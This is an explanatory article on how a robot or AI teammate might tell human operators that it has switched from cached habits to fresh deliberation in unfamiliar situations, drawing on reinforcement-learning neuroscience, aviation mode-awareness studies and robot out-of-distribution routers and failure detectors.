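# How an AI teammate can signal that it is reasoning afresh in an unfamiliar situation

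## What is the difference between cached behaviour and deliberation?

An AI system that works with people can choose its next action in two broad ways. It can use cached behaviour, which means acting on a stored response or value that it learned earlier, without working out the consequences again. Or it can deliberate, which means generating more than one candidate action, weighing the candidates and acting on the result. Its teammates learn what to expect mostly by watching its cached behaviour, and those expectations can fail when it starts to deliberate. A deliberation signal is anything the system does to tell them that it has made this change, such as speaking a sentence, showing a light or moving differently. Researchers have done little work on that exact signal, but much more on the two ways of acting and on related signals, such as robots reporting uncertainty or asking for help.

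Suppose a tracked robot with one arm is searching a road tunnel after an earthquake, while an operator at the entrance follows it by camera and radio. Engineers trained the robot on thousands of rubble piles, all lying still on the floor, and it has a good stored response to them: slow down, find the widest gap and steer through. Four hundred metres in, it reaches a slab of concrete lining that has come away from the roof and hangs from its steel mesh, swaying slightly, with its lower edge about a metre above the road. Nothing like this occurs in the robot's training distribution, the range of situations in the data or experience it learned from, so the collapse is novel, or "out of distribution". The camera shows a wide gap under the slab. The robot can steer for that gap as it always has, or it can stop and work out a better response.

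### Caching and tree search

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) give the clearest account of these two options in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, a neuroscience paper that uses mathematics from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward. They asked why a brain would have two systems for choosing actions, and how it should choose between them when they disagree. In their model, both systems estimate how likely it is that reward will eventually follow if the animal takes a given action now and chooses as well as it can afterwards.

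Caching summarises an action's long-run value in a single number. Looking the number up takes almost no effort, but it doesn't show what the reward was or which steps led to it. Tree search stores what each action leads to and what each end point is worth. When the animal needs an action's value, it computes it by following the branches of possible futures and chaining short predictions together. This takes time and memory, and errors build up when the tree is deep. Much of the later literature uses the terms "model-free control" for caching and "model-based control" for tree search.

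Their worked example is a standard task from animal psychology. A hungry rat can press a lever, which drops a food pellet into a tray called the magazine, and can then enter the magazine to get the pellet. If it goes to the magazine first, it finds nothing. Write Q(s, a) for the value of action a in situation s. Then

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, the sum runs over every such situation, and the maximum picks out the best action a′ available there. At an end point the value is simply the reward, R. If food is worth 1, then entering the magazine after the pellet has dropped is worth 1, and so pressing the lever is worth 1 as well. A well-trained cache holds the same numbers, and so far nobody could tell the two systems apart by watching the rat.

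Now the experimenter makes the food worthless, either by letting the rat fill up on pellets beforehand or by pairing them with illness. R falls from 1 to 0. Tree search runs the calculation again and gets 0 for the magazine and 0 for the lever, at once, even though the rat has never yet pressed the lever and received a pellet it did not want. The cached value of pressing stays at 1. Nothing ties that number to the pellet, and only fresh experience of pressing and getting the bad result would bring it down. (Experimenters run the test without delivering any food, to keep the rat from learning about the changed outcome as it goes.)

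Real rats show both patterns. After moderate training, they press the lever much less once the food loses its value, but after long training with one lever and one food, they keep pressing. Each system also seems able to control behaviour without the other. When experimenters damage the dopamine supply to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, heavily trained rats still press less for devalued food. When they damage parts of the prefrontal cortex, even moderately trained rats keep pressing.

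The tunnel operator could run much the same test on the robot. Suppose the operator radios that another crew has already searched the bay behind the next rubble pile. If the robot computes the value of going there from what it expects to find, that value drops when the message arrives. If it acts on a stored link between "gap ahead" and "steer through", it drives into the bay anyway.

### Which one gets control?

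Arbitration is the process that decides whether cached behaviour or deliberation controls the next action. Daw and colleagues proposed that the less uncertain system should take control. In their model, each system has a best estimate of an action's value and a spread of possible values. The animal uses the estimate from the system with the smaller spread (variance), even if the other system's estimate is higher. Uncertainty here means ignorance of the true odds, not risk. An action that is rewarded half the time is risky, but its value is certain if the system has learned those odds exactly.

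The two systems are uncertain for different reasons. Early in training, tree search has the advantage, because each new experience immediately changes its estimates throughout the tree, while a cache updates its estimates one step at a time. With more training the cache catches up, but tree search still has computational error, which grows with each extra step of search. In the simulations, this error is enough for the cache to take control of the lever press, which is two steps from the food. Tree search keeps control of magazine entry, which is one step away. It also keeps control of the lever press if the rat has to learn two actions (a lever and a chain) for two different foods, because the same amount of experience is then spread across more actions and outcomes. The rats' behaviour fits these results, though Daw and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on magazine entry is weaker.

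Their theory also predicts that an unexpected change in the task should favour search, because the old data lose their relevance and caching needs more data than tree search does. By that rule, the robot should deliberate in front of the hanging slab. But the rule works only if the robot's estimate of its uncertainty rises in unfamiliar situations, and a trained robot may not have such an estimate. Detecting unfamiliar situations is a separate engineering problem.

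Sang Wan Lee, John O'Doherty and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology tested whether people arbitrate like this, in a study described in R&D World's *Pinpointing the brain's arbitrator* (2014). Participants moved through on-screen rooms to collect coloured coins while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers changed which colours could be exchanged for money, and how reliably a choice led to a particular room. The model that best matched the choices had two systems making separate predictions and an arbitrator that tracked how accurate each had been and gave more control to the more reliable one. Activity in two areas at the front of the brain fitted the arbitrator's role, and the arbitrator's connections suggested that it worked mainly by increasing or reducing the habit system's influence.

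Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, point out that a running tally of errors is an attractive measure of uncertainty because it takes little computation. An arbitrator that needed as much computation as planning would cancel out what the cache saves. The arbitrator therefore estimates the cache's uncertainty from errors about reward, and the planner's from errors about which situation comes next. Brain scans alone can't show that the region arbitrates. *Neurostimulation Reveals Context-Dependent Arbitration Between Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* adds causal evidence. Exciting or inhibiting part of the left prefrontal cortex with a weak current shifted control between the two systems in opposite directions.

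Kim and colleagues gave 24 adults a similar token-collecting task and varied the number of choices at the second stage (two or four) and the predictability of the moves between stages (90 to 10, or 50 to 50). People planned more when they had more choices, although the researchers had expected the extra choices to overwhelm planning. But when the task was both complex and unpredictable, people fell back on cached control. A strange collapse in the tunnel is likely to be both. A token-collecting study of 24 people is weak evidence about how a robot will behave, but it is a reason to doubt that hard cases automatically get the most thought.

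Reliability may not be the only factor either. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, argue that the brain treats planning as effortful and uses it when the extra reward justifies the effort. In their experiments, multiplying the possible reward by five made people plan more, but only in a version of the task where planning earned more. Bigger rewards do not make either system's predictions more accurate, so a rule based purely on reliability cannot explain the shift. *When models matter* (2026) reports a related finding, that participants relied more on planning in a later test if their practice trials had switched more often between starting points. A planner can carry over knowledge between starting points in a way that a cache cannot. On this view, a system might deliberate even in a familiar situation because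 a mistake would have serious consequences.

These definitions apply readily to machines because they came from machine learning. The findings about rats and people don't show how any particular robot arbitrates between cached behaviour and deliberation, because an engineer can build in any arbitration rule, or none.

### Propose, promote, act

Tree search is one way to deliberate, but a more general definition has three steps. A system proposes a set of candidates based on its current picture of the situation, promotes some over others by some criterion, and then acts on the outcome. A reaction is the limiting case in which the system proposes only one candidate and acts on it directly, as a thermostat does.

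When the robot steers for the gap under the slab simply because it usually steers for gaps, it is reacting. If it deliberates, it might propose driving under the slab, lifting the edge with its arm, or reversing to a side passage it passed earlier. It would then estimate the likely result of each. The mesh may snag the arm, lifting may bring down more of the roof, and the side passage takes twenty minutes but has a solid ceiling, so the robot reverses. The quality of its decision depends at least as much on which options it proposes as on how well it weighs them, because it can't choose the side passage if it never considers it.

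It is more useful to say that deliberation starts when a system works out afresh what its options would lead to. The definition is loose enough that it could also cover a rat acting on cached values, since the rat still compares two numbers, 1 for the lever and 0 for the magazine, and picks the larger. Calling this deliberation would not help a teammate much, because the numbers come from earlier learning and comparing them works out nothing new about the present case.

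### A matter of degree

Even under this definition, most real deliberation involves a good deal of habit. The robot in the tunnel could take an enormous number of actions, nearly all of them pointless, so something has to narrow them down before it can weigh any. In people, stored values seem to do this. Across nine experiments with 3,972 US residents, *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them* found that people use cached values that take little effort to use to bring a few good candidates to mind before they deliberate. Similarly, Kool and colleagues describe how people can pick a goal by its stored value and then plan how to reach it. If the robot takes "get past the obstacle" as its goal because that has always been the goal, it can plan very carefully and still never consider turning back.

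Habit can also finish what planning starts. A system can search a few steps ahead and then use cached values for everything beyond, a strategy that Kool and colleagues call planning until habit. With a search of depth d, the value of a course of action is roughly

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_d + (cached value of the situation reached after d steps)

where each r is the reward expected at that step. Set d to zero and the formula gives pure caching. Let d grow without limit and it gives pure tree search. In a three-stage experiment by Keramati and colleagues, which Kool and colleagues review, people appeared to plan as far as the second stage and to rely on cached values for the third. Under time pressure they dropped to cached values for both. So "is it deliberating?" is partly a question of how far ahead, and the answer can change with the clock.

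Deliberation can also update cached values. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment by Gershman, Markman and Otto in which participants first learned that action A was better than action B at a starting point. In a separate phase, they learned that the place B led to was better than the place A led to, without ever going through the whole sequence from the start. Back at the starting point, they shifted towards B. A distracting task during the separate phase weakened the shift, and a short rest before the final test strengthened it. Distraction during the final test made no difference, although it normally impairs planning. This suggests that participants had already done the planning in the background and were by then acting on updated stored values.

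The robot could do the same. Once it has worked out that it should reverse to a side passage when the lining hangs loose, it can store that response and retrieve it from the cache at the next hanging slab. A kind of situation that requires deliberation at first may therefore stop requiring it.

Cached behaviour and deliberation still look like distinct kinds of computation, but their locations in the brain overlap. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, measured a signal in the ventral striatum that they expected to reflect only cached values. It reflected both cached values and values computed by planning, in about the mixture that best explained people's choices. Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, recorded from single neurons in four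 brain regions of macaque monkeys. According to a reviewer's summary published with the study, some of the relevant variables appeared in all four regions, and planning-related information was stronger in two.

### What deliberation is for

Deliberation does not always produce a system's choice. *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* argues that human deliberation serves several purposes and lists four: response control, response generation, response justification and regulation. A robot that holds back from the gap and then comes up with the side passage would be using deliberation for control and generation. In justification, the system already has a response and deliberates to find reasons for it.

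*System 2 and Cognitive transparency* (Beauvais, Voudouri and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies, with a total of 300 people, that tested whether deliberation helps people justify their intuitions. Participants solved reasoning problems under time pressure in one block and without it in another, and always had unlimited time to explain their answers. In two of the three tasks, they more often gave sound explanations for correct answers when they had not been rushed. The researchers conclude that deliberation helps people find reasons for correct intuitions. That may be so, but some unhurried participants could have reached their answers by deliberating, which would make those answers easier to explain.

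There is better support for the more basic point that an answer does not show how someone reached it. Suppose people can win a prize by drawing a red marble from one of two trays, one with 1 red marble in 10 and the other with 9 in 100. The small tray gives better odds, but the large one is tempting because it has more red marbles. Psychologists long held that choosing correctly in such cases requires deliberation to overrule intuition. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviews the evidence on logical, moral and cooperative choices and finds no solid grounds for believing that some answers cannot be reached by intuition. Earlier studies had found that time pressure and distraction hindered the supposedly deliberate answers, but later work often failed to confirm this. In one meta-analysis that De Neys cites, limiting deliberation raised the share of cooperative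 choices by an average of only 3.1%.

So an operator who sees the robot back away from the slab and head for the side passage can't tell from the manoeuvre alone whether the robot worked it out or had it stored. The reasons the robot gives afterwards may not show which it was either. It also takes separate evidence to establish whether a model's displayed reasoning drives its actions at all.

### Novelty, deliberation and likely failure

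When the robot faces the hanging slab, the situation could be novel, the robot could be deliberating, and it could be likely to fail. All three could be true at once, but each can also be true without the others, though it is easy to treat one as a sign of the other two.

A situation can be novel without making the cached response wrong. If, in another invented case, a lorry has shed its load of tyres across one lane of the tunnel, the pile is out of distribution because the robot's training contained no tyres. But the other lane is clear, so the robot can drive round without trouble using its cached response, "find the widest gap, steer through". Plenty of novelty is like this, lying in features that make no difference to what the robot should do.

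The rats with two actions and two foods were deliberating even though they were in a familiar situation and choosing well. After long training nothing in the box was new to them, yet they still adjusted their behaviour when one of the foods lost its value, which indicates search. A robot that plans whenever the stakes are high would similarly stop to deliberate in a stretch of tunnel it has already driven fifty times.

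The overtrained rat with one lever and one food is likely to keep pressing for a pellet it no longer wants. It is acting from cached behaviour in a box it knows thoroughly. The change in the food arguably makes the situation novel, but nothing the rat can see, hear or smell as it presses the lever has changed, so a detector that looked for unfamiliar surroundings would miss the problem. The same is true of the robot heading for the bay that another crew has already searched.

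The operator should worry most when the situation is new and the robot is likely to fail but is not deliberating. For example, the robot classifies the space under the slab as an ordinary gap and steers into it at its usual speed. Because it has not begun to deliberate, even a perfectly accurate deliberation signal would not alert the operator.

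## Why would a human teammate need to know which one is running?

If the robot at the hanging slab starts to deliberate, the operator needs to know about the change only if it affects something the operator has to do, which it usually will. While the robot drives, the operator is deciding when to send in a stretcher party, where people can safely stand and whether there is time to study a second camera. Each decision depends on a guess about what the robot will do in the next few minutes.

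### What team members need from each other

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technology, call this kind of coordinated work joint activity and describe four requirements for it. The parties need a "basic compact", an often unspoken agreement to work together, which commits them to put some of their own short-term goals aside, correct misunderstandings they notice, and warn the others before dropping out. They need to be predictable, because people can plan their own actions only if they can foresee what their partners will do. They need to be directable, so that each can change what the others are doing as conditions change. And they need common ground, the shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they rely on to coordinate.

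Teammates have to work to maintain common ground. In one army exercise, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell from the display who had noticed the event, so he called a member of his staff to make sure he had seen it.

A driver who is rushing someone to hospital may have good reason to break the usual rules of the road, and may turn on the hazard lights to show that his actions are less predictable than usual. Other drivers can't tell from the lights whether he will overtake or run a red light, but they know to stop assuming that he will drive normally, which is enough for them to leave more room. A deliberation signal could be useful in the same way, even before the robot has settled on a plan.

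In aviation, a missing signal can leave a crew unprepared to take over. When ice builds up unevenly on an aircraft's wings, one side loses more lift than the other, and the autopilot can correct for this without the crew noticing. The aircraft flies steadily until the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct. The crew may then take over too late or unprepared, and the aircraft lurches as control passes to them. The autopilot is not deliberating, but the crew's problem is similar to that of an AI's human teammate, because smooth behaviour hides a change they would want to prepare for.

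The same line of research lists ten challenges for making automation a team player. A machine should keep to the compact, model what its partners are doing, be predictable, be directable, make its status and intentions obvious, interpret its partners' signals, negotiate goals, plan collaboratively, help manage attention and help limit the effort of coordinating. A deliberation signal is one way of making status obvious, though it also takes up attention. Some of the challenges conflict, since a machine that adapts better to new circumstances can become harder to predict. Deliberation is a clear example, because a robot that can think of the side passage is more useful than one that always steers for the gap, but the operator can foresee less of what it will do. When people can't foresee what a human partner will do, they often imagine how they would think in the same position, but this works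 much less well with a machine.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, single out two properties that designers should build in from the start. Observability means people can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next. Directability means they can redirect it smoothly when they see a need to. The two are connected here because an operator who doesn't know the robot's plan is still open has no reason to offer advice on it.

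The signal isn't strictly necessary, because the robot can reach the side passage without telling anyone. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, distinguish hard constraints, which make an activity possible or impossible, from "soft interdependence", where one party could manage alone but does better with help. Their examples include a colleague who mentions that she is running late or that it has started to rain. They suggest that great teams differ from good ones in how well they handle soft interdependence, although they base this on their own observations rather than an experiment. A deliberation signal is a case of soft interdependence, so the argument for it depends on how much it helps.

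### What changes for the operator

The most obvious change is in timing. Suppose the robot normally takes about a minute to get past a rubble pile, and the operator uses that minute to update the search map. At the slab it stops, and two minutes later it still hasn't moved. From the entrance, a robot comparing options looks just like one with a jammed track or a frozen computer. The operator might restart it, which would erase its planning, or send someone in to free it, which would put a person under a loose roof for no reason.

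The robot might also do a wider range of things when it reasons afresh. When it runs on cached behaviour, it slows down and creeps forward through the widest gap, so a rescuer can reasonably follow a few metres behind. That is a bad place to stand if the robot might reverse. The rescuer can move to the side without knowing which option the robot will choose.

Past experience with the robot becomes a weaker guide. Suppose the operator has watched it clear 50 rubble piles without a failure. If each pile carries the same chance p of going wrong, the probability of seeing no failures in 50 attempts is

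(1 − p)⁵⁰

This drops below 5% once p is above about 6%, so the operator can be fairly confident that the robot fails on no more than about 6% of such piles. But the calculation assumes that the next obstacle is of the same kind and that the robot will handle it the same way. Neither assumption holds at the slab, so the operator can't use the 50 successes to put a limit on the failure rate there. A record of how the robot's deliberate choices have turned out would be more relevant, but the operator can only build one by knowing which choices were deliberate.

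Finally, when the robot reasons afresh, the operator has a chance to influence the plan before the robot starts carrying it out. Suppose a medical team has just set up in the side passage. If the operator says so while the robot is still comparing options, the robot can rule out that route, but if the news comes ten minutes into the drive back, it has to undo ten minutes of driving. With cached behaviour, the robot acts almost as soon as it sees an obstacle, so the operator has little time to step in.

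### Pilots who lost track of the mode

The best evidence that such hidden changes mislead skilled people comes from airliners. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how pilots use the flight management system, a computer that can fly an aircraft along a programmed route. Each of its many modes has its own rules for controlling height, speed or direction. Pilots choose modes, but the system also changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or is about to leave its safe speed range.

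Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737 pilots at one airline, asking for cases in which the system had surprised them, and 135 replied. Twenty-eight reports described mode changes the pilots had not commanded. Most often, a pilot had selected a rate of climb or descent that took the airspeed out of its target range. The system then switched to another mode to protect the speed, and the rate of climb or descent could change dramatically. Pilots who had been surprised were probably more likely to reply, so the replies show which kinds of surprise occur but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

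A simulator study gives a better idea of how common the problem was. It tested 20 pilots, 14 of whom had considerable experience on the aircraft. Just before take-off, the researchers asked them how they would abort it at 40 knots. At that speed the autothrottle is still increasing engine power to take-off thrust, so a pilot who pulls the throttles back must also disconnect it, or the throttles will move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step, and only three of the 16 realised their mistake when the researchers asked about it directly. Later the researchers cut the radio signal that guides the final descent. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although the indicators had disappeared from the display they were looking at.

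Not knowing which mode is running can be fatal. In Sarter and Woods's account of the 1990 Bangalore crash, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the one he had set before. Within that range, the selection triggered a descent mode that idled the engines and ignored the programmed altitude limits. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

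Woods and Sarter (1997), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, use "mode awareness" to mean knowing the automation's current and future status and behaviour, and "automation surprise" to mean what happens when it acts unexpectedly or fails to act as expected. Sarter and Woods (2000), in a paper of the same title, ran full simulated missions on the more advanced Airbus A320 and still found mode errors and surprises. Pilots seemed to have more opportunities to intervene late or not at all, possibly because the system did more by itself.

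These findings apply in part to the tunnel. They show that trained professionals can miss a change in how a machine is working, mainly in unusual situations with little time, which is when a robot is most likely to need to deliberate. Making the information available is not enough, since pilots missed the active modes even though the cockpit displays indicated them. Some of the pilots who got the aborted take-off wrong could explain the autothrottle correctly afterwards, but had not applied what they knew.

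The main difference is that a flight mode follows fixed rules. A pilot who knows and understands the mode can predict what the aircraft will do. An operator who knows that the robot is deliberating knows that the usual prediction is unsafe, but has no new one. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA study of systems that people oversee, traces mode problems to misidentifying the current mode and to difficulty understanding and predicting its behavior. A bare deliberation signal would address the misidentification but do little to help the operator understand or predict what the robot will do.

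A more recent case did involve a hidden switch between quick responses and reasoning. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT automatically sent some questions to a fast model and others to a model that spent more computing time on them. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports that the switch broke for part of a day, and that chief executive Sam Altman said GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. Users complained of simple mistakes in maths and geography. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Fortune (2025) he suspected the system sometimes sent parts of one question to different models and joined answers that did not quite agree, though he could not confirm it.

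OpenAI's response covered both observability and directability. In a company update that Willison (2025) reproduced, it promised to make clearer which model was answering and to make "thinking" easier to turn on manually. Soon afterwards, users could choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. This is only an anecdote about a product launch, and nobody measured whether the label helped people judge the answers, but it shows that users can mistake a change of process for a decline in the system's ability.

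### Learning how a teammate decides

A live signal is useful only if the person already knows something about how the machine behaves. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared ways of giving people that background. Sixty university students and staff who played video games took part in a simulated reconnaissance mission. Each flew one aircraft while an AI agent flew another, and together they had to identify targets and then the hostile ones' weapons. Identifying a weapon meant flying close enough to get hit, and the agent's aircraft could take more damage than the human's.

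The researchers put 20 people in each of three groups. One group read a six-page document about the agent's decision rules, strengths and weaknesses, another flew a practice round with the agent, and a control group learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes each.

In interviews afterwards, 23 participants said that understanding how the agent made decisions, especially how it planned its path and chose targets, was valuable because it helped them anticipate and direct the agent. Thirteen mentioned that knowing its strengths and weaknesses helped them divide up the work. But most people found the exact formulas behind the agent's priorities too complex to use during play. People who did not understand the mode in which the agent set its own priorities tended to avoid it. Eight people in the practice group said that this mode worked well, compared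 with two in the other groups combined.

As a side effect, people who read the document tended to hand the agent all the dangerous work while they identified targets from a safe distance, because they had quickly learned that it was tougher. This reliably earned about 1,300 points but ruled out the bonus for finishing early, because the agent could not identify every weapon in time by itself. The practice group experimented more. The average scores were almost the same, at 1,287 for the document group, 1,295 for the practice group and 1,275 for the control group.

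So people valued knowing how their teammate decided, and used that knowledge, but it did not raise their scores. The agent also followed fixed rules and never deliberated. The study therefore supports teaching people in advance how a machine makes decisions, but provides little evidence on whether they would benefit from hearing that the process has just changed. Such a message needs care because the document affected people's risk-taking. An operator who hears "unfamiliar situation" might always choose the most cautious response, even when someone is waiting for rescue.

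### Are the next action and its chance of success enough?

One reasonable objection is that the operator only needs to know what the machine will do next and how likely that is to work. On this view, whether the machine's answer came from a cache or a search matters only to the engineer.

Decent evidence supports this view. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) asked 272 people to judge from a short profile whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Some worked alone, and others saw predictions from an AI that was right 80% of the time, along with different kinds of extra information.

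| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone, and the group that saw confidence scores also beat the AI's own 80%. Yet the groups gave similar ratings of how well they understood the AI.

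The same experiment shows when this approach fails. Behzad and colleagues chose the 40 cases so that the AI got eight wrong and was overconfident in four of those. People who saw the confidence score were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong and unsure, but more likely to follow it when it was wrong and overconfident. Outcome information is only as reliable as the estimate behind it. If a robot learned to estimate its chances from rubble lying on the floor, its report of "90% likely to succeed" is much less reliable under a hanging slab. An operator who knows that the situation is unfamiliar to the robot has reason to discount the number.

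A simpler difficulty is that a robot that is still deliberating has not yet chosen its next action, so it has none to report. A defender of the outcome view could reply that it should report its options instead, for example a 60% chance of reversing and a 30% chance of lifting the slab, with a decision within a minute. If those numbers were reliable, the operator would hardly need to be told that the robot was deliberating, because the numbers would already signal it. But a robot in an unfamiliar situation may not be able to produce reliable numbers. It is easier for the robot to signal only that the usual expectations no longer hold, as a driver does with hazard lights.

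The outcome view is right for many actions. When the robot steers round the spilled tyres, the operator only needs to know that it is about to go left and will probably get through. The action is short, the success estimate comes from similar manoeuvres, and nothing the operator knows would change the choice.

Knowing which process is running matters more when the operator has information that the robot lacks. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) analyses this mathematically for a person and an AI that classify cases together. If the person combines the two sources of evidence perfectly, the team is at least as accurate as either member alone, and strictly more accurate unless the AI's evidence already contains the person's. But people may not know how far the two overlap. Suppose the robot gives the side passage a 90% chance of success, and the operator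 knows that water is rising there. The operator should leave the estimate alone if the robot has already taken the water into account, but if it hasn't, the estimate is far too high. The number is the same in both cases, so the operator has to know what went into it. Johnson and colleagues similarly argue that a person who approves a machine's actions depends on the machine for the reasoning behind its decision as well as for its level of confidence.

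Showing the reasoning also has a drawback, however. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) ran an experiment with 752 people and found that seeing the AI's reasoning made participants trust it more and use their own private knowledge less. For example, an operator who reads a fluent argument for the side passage might never mention the water.

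## How can a system detect an unfamiliar situation and switch to deliberation?

A trained network outputs a steering command for a picture of the hanging slab just as it does for an ordinary rubble pile. Engineers have to add a measure of how unfamiliar the situation is and a rule that makes the robot deliberate when that measure is high.

### Scoring how unfamiliar a scene is

Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *Act, Think or Abstain*, built such a measure for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. These models contain a "backbone", a network already trained on large amounts of images and text, and a second part that turns the backbone's output into movement. Izzo and colleagues did not train the backbone any further, but added a small router to the model. Before the robot moves, the router selects whether the robot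 should act at once, think first or abstain from the task.

The router first collects features, the numbers the backbone uses to represent its input. In SmolVLA, the smaller of the two models tested, the images give 768 numbers and the instruction gives 960. The router puts both lists on the same scale and joins them, so that it can also detect a mismatch between a scene and an instruction. It then compresses the 1,728 numbers to 64 with principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the examples vary most. Estimating what is normal in all 1,728 dimensions would take far more computation.

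Next, the router compares the 64 numbers with a Gaussian mixture, a description of the familiar examples as a few overlapping clouds, each with its own centre and spread. Izzo and colleagues used three clouds and fitted them mainly to tasks the robot had completed, so "familiar" here means close to past successes. The distance from a new situation z to a cloud is

D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

where μ is the cloud's centre and Σ, the covariance matrix, describes how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. This is the Mahalanobis distance. The router works it out for all three clouds and keeps the smallest value as its score.

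Two dimensions are enough to see what the formula does. Take one cloud with its centre at (0, 0), a variance of 4 in the first direction and 1 in the second, and no correlation between them. The formula becomes √(x²/4 + y²/1), which gives

- for the point (4, 1): √(16/4 + 1/1) = √5 ≈ 2.24
- for the point (2, 5): √(4/4 + 25/1) = √26 ≈ 5.10

The points' straight-line distances from the centre are similar, at 4.12 and 5.39, but (2, 5) scores more than twice as high because it is far out in a direction in which familiar examples hardly vary. The slab could be a similar case, since the rubble piles in the robot's training differed a lot in size and colour but all lay on the floor. If a second cloud with the same spread were centred on (2, 6), the score for (2, 5) would drop to 1, because only the nearest cloud counts.

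Finally, a small neural network converts the score into probabilities for "act", "think" and "abstain", and the router picks the most probable. If it picks "think", the robot waits while the backbone describes where the objects are, how they relate to each other and what intermediate goals the instruction implies. The router adds this text to the instruction and recalculates the score. The robot acts only if the new result is "act", and a second "think" counts as "abstain".

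In the tunnel, the model might add "slab hanging from mesh, lower edge one metre above road" to the instruction and then run the same learned policy as before. This falls short of full deliberation because the model doesn't propose several actions and weigh them. An operator told that the robot was thinking would be wrong to assume that it was comparing the gap with the side passage. In the second check, the camera view stays the same, so any change in the score comes from the added words. A fluent but wrong description could therefore make a strange scene look familiar.

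### How well the router works

Izzo and colleagues first tested whether the router could sort examples into the three classes, using simulated tabletop tasks from a benchmark called LIBERO and recordings from other robot arms. They report the F1 score, which combines precision P (how many of the examples given a label deserve it) with recall R (how many of the examples that deserve the label get it):

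F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Averaged over the three classes, F1 was 85.8% with SmolVLA and 87.5% with π0, a larger model. A similar network trained directly on the joined features, without the distance score, reached only 62.3% with SmolVLA. It was good at "act" and "abstain" but recognised only 10.5% of the "think" cases. Most of the useful information came from the images, which alone gave 84.3%, against 54.8% for the instruction. Giving the classifier every available score made it worse (71.4%), so adding more measures of unfamiliarity does not necessarily help.

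They then let the router control whole tasks in simulation, including a version of the benchmark that changes the objects, positions, wording, tasks or surroundings. Over 1,440 attempts, 720 with each model, the router abstained 682 times, and 641 of those attempts would otherwise have failed. Successes rose by 23 with SmolVLA and by 48 with π0. So the router helped mainly by stopping failing attempts early, and thinking rescued relatively few.

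The real-robot trial used a small arm and a model trained on 100 demonstrations. The arm attempted 30 tasks three times each, with and without the router. Some tasks were partly novel, with familiar instructions but unfamiliar objects on the table. Others were fully novel, with ambiguous instructions, and involved objects absent from training.

| Tasks (30 runs each) | Acted at once | Thought, then acted | Thought, then stopped | Stopped at once | Successes without router | Successes with router |
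|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 26 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 29 |
| Partly novel | 4 | 11 | 8 | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| Fully novel | 0 | 5 | 9 | 16 | 2 | 4 |

The arm succeeded in 48 of the 50 runs that the router allowed. Of the 40 runs that the router stopped, 34 would have failed and six were stopped unnecessarily. The four partly novel runs that skipped deliberation all succeeded, but someone relying on the router for a deliberation signal would have received none in those runs, even though there were new objects on the table.

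The "think" class is the weakest part of the design. Izzo and colleagues had plenty of successes and failures to learn from, but few real examples of situations in between, so they made them up by mixing the features of a success with those of a failure:

z_think = λ z_success + (1 − λ) z_failure

They drew λ at random from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so about 41% of the mixtures are more than 90% success or more than 90% failure. Real in-between cases may look nothing like these mixtures. The slab resembles an ordinary obstacle in most respects but differs in one that matters, rather than falling halfway between a pile the robot can pass and one it can't. The F1 scores seem to depend partly on mixtures of the same kind, so the robot trial is better evidence, despite its small size.

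The other main limit is that the router chooses only once, at the first timestep. In the tunnel, it would score the view from the entrance, find an ordinary road tunnel and choose "act" 400 metres before the slab. Engineers could run it again at each obstacle, but it would still miss a slab that began to swing after the robot had set off. Izzo and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest scoring the situation repeatedly during the task.

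The router's choice would be very easy to signal to a teammate because it is an explicit event that happens before the robot moves. A line of code could announce every "think" or "abstain". However, "think" delays the first movement by only 1.6 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for "act", so the robot might already be moving by the time the operator had read the message.

### Monitoring during the task

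Runtime failure detectors keep checking for signs of failure after the robot has started. *SAFE* (2025) presents one for vision-language-action models. A small network, trained on successful and failed runs, takes the model's internal features as input at every step and outputs a failure score. If the score crosses a threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past successful runs to set a threshold for each moment of the task. The engineer chooses an error rate α, say 5%, and the method sets the thresholds so that at most that share of new successful runs should cross a threshold at any point. This guarantee assumes the new runs come from the same conditions as the old ones.

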